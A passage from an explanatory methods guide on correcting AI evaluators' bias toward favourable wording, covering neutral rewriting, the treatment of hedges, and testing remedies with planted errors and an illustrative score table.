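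### Rewriting every text into neutral prose

A language model could rewrite every submission in the same plain style before the evaluator sees it. This targets praise, enthusiasm and confident tone at once, and requires one extra model call per text.

The rewriting model can change the substance of a text. While preparing their training data, Zhou and colleagues found that a reply meant only to look more attractive had turned into a useful guide to debating, which made it the better answer. A rewriting model may also correct an arithmetic mistake that the evaluator was supposed to find.

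Hedges are the hardest part. These sentences about the water filter need different treatment:

| Original | Safe neutral version |
|---|---|
| "The filter removed an extraordinary 80% of the lead." | "The filter removed 80% of the lead." |
| "The average appears to be 80%", where the report lists every result | "The average is 80%", if the calculation confirms it |
| "It may do as well in kitchens, where the water is warmer." | No change |
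| "It may do as well in kitchens." | No change |

The first two changes remove nothing the evaluator needs. In the last two, changing "may" to "will" would express more certainty than the author did, whether or not the author gives a reason for the doubt.

A cautious rewriting rule would remove praise and unsupported boosters but leave most hedges alone. It would only partly reduce the effect, because hedging caused most of the difference between versions in the research-paper experiment. A better approach is to split the task. The evaluator can first rate the strength of the evidence from a plain list of methods and results that has been checked against the paper, then read the original wording to judge whether the conclusions fit that evidence.

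### Testing the remedy on planted errors

Matched versions can't show whether the evaluator still notices real faults after a remedy, so the tester also needs texts with known errors. Hwang and colleagues used three kinds of error in their maths solutions: wrong calculations, faulty reasoning with correct calculations, and misused symbols. For research papers, the tester could reuse the changes suggested earlier for testing content checks, such as reversing a conclusion. A person should confirm that each change makes the text worse.

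Each text needs four versions: sound and plain, sound and favourable, flawed and plain, and flawed and favourable. The *wording shift* is the average amount by which favourable wording raises the score. The *error gap* is the average amount by which sound versions outscore flawed ones with the same wording. These invented scores show how different remedies might perform.

| Remedy | Sound, plain | Sound, favourable | Flawed, plain | Flawed, favourable | Wording shift | Error gap |
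|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 8.4 | 5.0 | 5.8 | +0.6 | 2.8 |
| Remove labels | 8.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Rewrite neutrally | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Retrain | 8.0 | 7.2 | 5.0 | 4.2 | −0.8 | 3.0 |

In this case, removing labels reduces the effect without discarding information. Rewriting texts neutrally removes the score shift caused by favourable wording, but it also removes most of the score gap between flawed and correct texts, perhaps because the rewriting model repaired the errors. Retraining the evaluator preserves that gap but replaces the bonus for favourable wording with a penalty larger than the bonus. A test that used favourable wording only in flawed texts would have missed this penalty and made the retrained evaluator look excellent.

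Dividing the wording shift by the error gap also shows whether a remedy has reduced the effect of favourable wording or only compressed the scores. Without a remedy, the ratio is 0.6/2.8, or about 21%. A remedy that squeezed all the scores into half the range would halve both numbers, and favourable wording would still shift the score about 21% as much as a real error does.

The planted errors should include small ones, since an evaluator can stop noticing subtle flaws while still catching obvious ones. Some should also overstate certainty, for example by using "will" where the evidence supports only "may", to test whether the remedy preserves justified hedges.

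The tester should decide in advance both the margin for the wording shift and how much the remedy may shrink the error gap. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* set its 10-point threshold in a written plan before 11,159 of its 11,519 analysed runs. The final test should use phrases and errors that were not used to develop the remedy, because an evaluator can learn to disregard "professionally refined" and still reward "carefully polished".
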